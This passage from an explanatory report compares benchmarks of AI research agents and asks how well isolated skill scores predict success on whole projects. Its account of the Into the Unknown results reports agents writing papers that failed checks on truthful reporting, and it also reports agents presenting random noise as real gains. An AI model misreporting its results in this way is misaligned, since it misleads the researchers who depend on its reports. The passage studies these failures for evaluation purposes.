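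A fairer comparison would put human papers through the same tests. The two originals were only submissions at the time, and their authors had spent far longer than six days on them. Human papers also contain many reporting errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study in which a program called statcheck found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of the psychology papers it checked. Statcheck only looks for numbers that contradict each other within a paper, so it doesn't measure how often people report a number from the wrong experiment. Many human papers would presumably fail Into the Unknown's check as well, since few researchers keep a timestamped plan and a log of every run, but the agents had been told about these requirements in advance. The 114 failures show that the agents' papers need checking, but a human baseline would be needed to tell whether they are less truthful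 than human papers.

The models in the shadow evaluations are out of date. Opus 4.8 did far worse than the newer Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Into the Unknown tested both, and the number of papers passing the integrity check rose from none with Opus 4.8 to four with Opus 5.5. It rose from six with GPT-5.6 Sol to 11 with GPT-6 Astra. Truthful reporting therefore seems to be improving quickly, at least among the leading models. None of them has yet fully met a scientist's standard for the research itself, though GPT-6 Astra came closest. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and stronger models.

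Those who expect AI research to be automated soon can reply that the present failures matter less than the trend. Yamada and colleagues point out that once something in machine learning begins to work, even badly, it often improves a surprising amount within a few years. Progress might also not require open-ended research if agents can go far enough by improving measurable scores, as they did in REE. Kirgis and colleagues concede they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended work.

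In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, who lead the shadow evaluations, answer with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If agents can do 80 days of a 100-day project a hundred times faster, the other 20 days remain, so the project takes about 21 days and runs nearly five times as fast. If agents can speed up only 50 of the days, it runs about twice as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan think the overall gain would be small if many such bottlenecks remain. But a fivefold gain would still be enormous for a laboratory, so the argument depends heavily on how many of the 100 days agents can take over.

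## Whether scores on separate skills predict success on whole projects

Measuring directly how many days of a 100-day project agents could take over requires a lot of expert time. In the shadow evaluations, experts spent days grading each paper. Isolated benchmarks take much less work, so a laboratory might hope to use their scores to forecast how often an agent will succeed on whole projects, or only which of two agents will do better. A score may be useful for comparing agents but nearly useless for predicting how often one will succeed.

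### Four models on three tests

Four models have results on the corrected SciCode (writing numerical code for research problems), the first release of Terminal-Bench-Science (workflows taken from scientists' own work) and Into the Unknown (writing new papers). For each model, the table gives the share of SciCode problems solved with the background text, the share of Terminal-Bench-Science attempts that succeeded, and the share of completeness and research conditions that its papers met.

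| Model | SciCode, original | SciCode, corrected | Terminal-Bench-Science | Into the Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.4% | 92.2% | 22.4% | 74.89% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.4% | 81.2% | 21.4% | 71.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.0% | 78.1% | 10.5% | 60.15% |
| Kimi K3 | 21.9% | 76.6% | 7.1% | 52.86% |

The models rank in the same order in each of the last three columns, but their scores differ widely from column to column. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly all of the SciCode problems but less than a quarter of the workflows, and none of the four models wrote a valid paper. On the original SciCode, Opus 4.8 ranks first and GPT-5.6 Sol ties with Fable 5, but all four solved between 14 and 16 of the 64 usable problems, so their scores barely differ.

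Two random orderings of four models would be identical one time in 24, so the match is suggestive, but it is also fragile. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 solved 52, 50 and 49 of the corrected problems in single runs, and a second run could easily reorder them. On single steps, Hu and colleagues found Opus 4.8 ahead of Fable 5, by 92.3% to 89.5%. In Terminal-Bench's results, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Fable 5 by only two successes in 210 attempts. Adding a fifth model can also make the orderings differ. Claude Opus 5 beat all four on Terminal-Bench-Science, yet met fewer of the conditions in Into the Unknown than GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5.

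Scores on Terminal-Bench-Science may be lower partly because its tasks are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of solving a corrected SciCode problem are about 12 to 1 (59 successes and 5 failures). Dividing each model's SciCode odds by 30 gives predicted Terminal-Bench-Science scores of 28%, 13%, 11% and 10%, in the table's order. The actual scores are 22%, 21%, 11% and 7%. The fit is reasonable except for Fable 5, but the divisor of 30 comes from the Terminal-Bench-Science results, and nobody could have worked it out from SciCode. It also depends heavily on how hard the benchmark's makers chose to make the tasks.

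Scores can differ just as much between two workflow benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 23.2% on FrontierPhysics, which also uses scientists' own projects. The five models with scores on both in the earlier tables rank in the same order, except for the top two, whose FrontierPhysics scores are not statistically distinguishable. A large drop from one test to another therefore does not by itself show that agents have trouble joining the stages of a project.

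### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has estimated how often its agents succeed on tasks that its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the figures, which OpenAI published in *Research acceleration* in November 2026. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

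Agents failed the longer tasks more often, but less often than the product rule from the section on EXP-Bench would predict. If each longer task amounted to two independent shorter ones, agents would have completed 0.46², or 21%, of them in October and 5% in March. Agents may repair some of their early mistakes, or the difficult steps may be concentrated in a few tasks. Researchers may also hand over a long task only when they expect it to go well.

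The kind of work affected agents' success more than the length of the task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, so an overall success rate would be a poor guide to how they did on either kind.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not account for the whole rise since March. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier finding that, over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a small part of what the agents did.

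OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). They said that people came up with the ideas OpenAI had sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

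Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research at a leading company, to show which parts of the job a rising score covers. (O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations.) Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises. Anthropic uses a similar definition when it estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI notes that this estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

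### Choosing which experiments to run

If agents mainly lack judgment, a benchmark could try to isolate that too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of it, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them when the problem is given. The model under test, the Researcher, writes no experiment code. It describes an experiment to a second agent, the Coder, which runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next one. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model gains no advantage from being a better programmer.

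All eight tasks are in AI research, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret to prevent contamination. Each allows 40 hours on one graphics processor. The team recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder and limits. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

The score, called the compute multiplier, is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the time the model needed. If a model takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2. If the model's final result is worse than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's result. If the model took 40 hours to reach that result and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

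Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably beat the experts, but by an uncertain margin. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. Recent models have therefore improved more in speed than in final quality.

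Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether separating the two roles changed the outcome. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 with a separate Coder and 0.80 when one agent did everything. The uncertainty is large, but this is more direct evidence than comparing unrelated benchmarks, because the problems and the model stayed the same.

In another check, they withheld the scoring measure from the models on four of the tasks. The tests in the section on REE lack this comparison. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the human experts had known the measure. Still, Opus 5 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the measure and about nine times as efficient without it.

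An agent can have a good multiplier despite poor experimental habits. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 but rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In Epoch AI's invention test, agents reported gains that came from this kind of random variation.

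None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify contained a newly invented component. But the human experts' submissions didn't contain one either, so the tasks may not reward invention within 40 hours.

### How far one general ability explains the scores

Stronger models tend to be better at many things, so rankings may carry over from one test to another. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index summarises this general ability by combining many benchmarks into one number for each model. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the index with their compute multiplier on a logarithmic scale, and two straight lines accounted for 95% of the variation between leading models.

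A similar pair of lines based only on the models' release dates accounted for 96%, so the index's fit is not strong evidence that general ability predicts skill at choosing experiments. Both the index and the multiplier have risen over time, so they would be correlated even if they had little to do with each other. A better test would compare models released at about the same time.

The relationship also changed abruptly with the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, for reasons the index alone doesn't explain. Before then, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. A forecast based on the old trend would have a 15.7-point gain doubling a model's efficiency at choosing experiments, while the new trend implies a more than tenfold increase.

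A single number also leaves out differences between skills. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models as "jagged" because they match experts on many difficult tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. It recommends measuring each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI's 79% and 25% are an example of this unevenness within one company's research.

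Even if models' scores on separate skills correlated strongly with their success on whole projects, those scores would not help much in predicting the result of a single attempt. On PaperBench, o1's scores for code alone correlated only weakly with its scores for the full replication. A laboratory might use a coding benchmark to choose a model and still not know which of that model's papers to trust.

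### Judgment at turning points

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions that can redirect a project. Over about six months, senior researchers supervised agents on 26 projects, in fields from robotics to biological imaging, and repeatedly corrected the agents' plans. The benchmark turns these corrections into 248 choices. For each one, a model reads the project's record up to just before the correction, then picks either the agent's original plan or the corrected one. Choosing at random would score 50%.

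In one case, a small language model scored zero on several groups of programming problems, and the agent planned to try a larger model. According to a note in the record, earlier checks had ruled out a fault in the scoring. The senior researcher told the agent to keep the small model and find suitable problems. An audit then showed that the scoring program had never extracted the model's answers, a fault that would also have affected a larger model.

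The table compares the results with scores on Terminal-Bench-Science.

| Model | Sci∏vot with the project record | Sci∏vot with the two plans only | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% | 22.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% | 8.6% |

Thirteen doctoral students and postdocs who were new to the projects scored 73.4% with access to the record and an AI assistant. Four of the five models did worse than chance, but their scores don't show how well they make research decisions in general. Every case began with a plan that a senior researcher had rejected, so the benchmark excludes decisions that agents got right without help. Sun and colleagues also kept almost only cases on which the models' answers varied. Grok 4.6 wrote the corrected plans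 using each project's later history, so those plans benefit from some hindsight.

More surprisingly, every model did worse with the project record than without it, although GPT-6 Astra's drop could be due to chance. The record contains the earlier agent's mistaken explanations as well as its data. In the scoring case, Opus 5 treated the note about earlier checks as established fact. A test that supplied only the two plans would have missed this weakness. It would also have ranked GPT-5.6 Sol last. With the record, the ranking matches Terminal-Bench-Science's except that the bottom two models are reversed.

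Asking the models to reconsider helped less than one might hope. Across all the models' answers, a first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302 new ones. A second corrected 264 and introduced 305. The recovery formula in the section on EXP-Bench assumes that checking never makes a correct answer wrong. If it does so with probability q, the chance of ending up right becomes

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r,

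where p is the chance of being right at first and r is the chance of repairing an error. In the first review, p was 39%, r was 28% and q was 31%, which gives the observed accuracy of 44%. When q is this high, a model that was usually right at first would do worse after checking.

Models also do worse than people on simpler tests of judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other people.

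These tests leave out some of the judgment a project requires. In Sci∏vot, the senior researcher has already noticed that the project is going wrong, and the better plan is one of the two options. Coming up with a good plan is a separate skill, which *rTaste* (2026) tests by asking models to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most of the proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction. *rTaste* suggests, as a next step, giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments and letting it revise its plans after the first results. Such a test would measure more of the missing judgment but be much closer to a workflow benchmark than to an isolated one.
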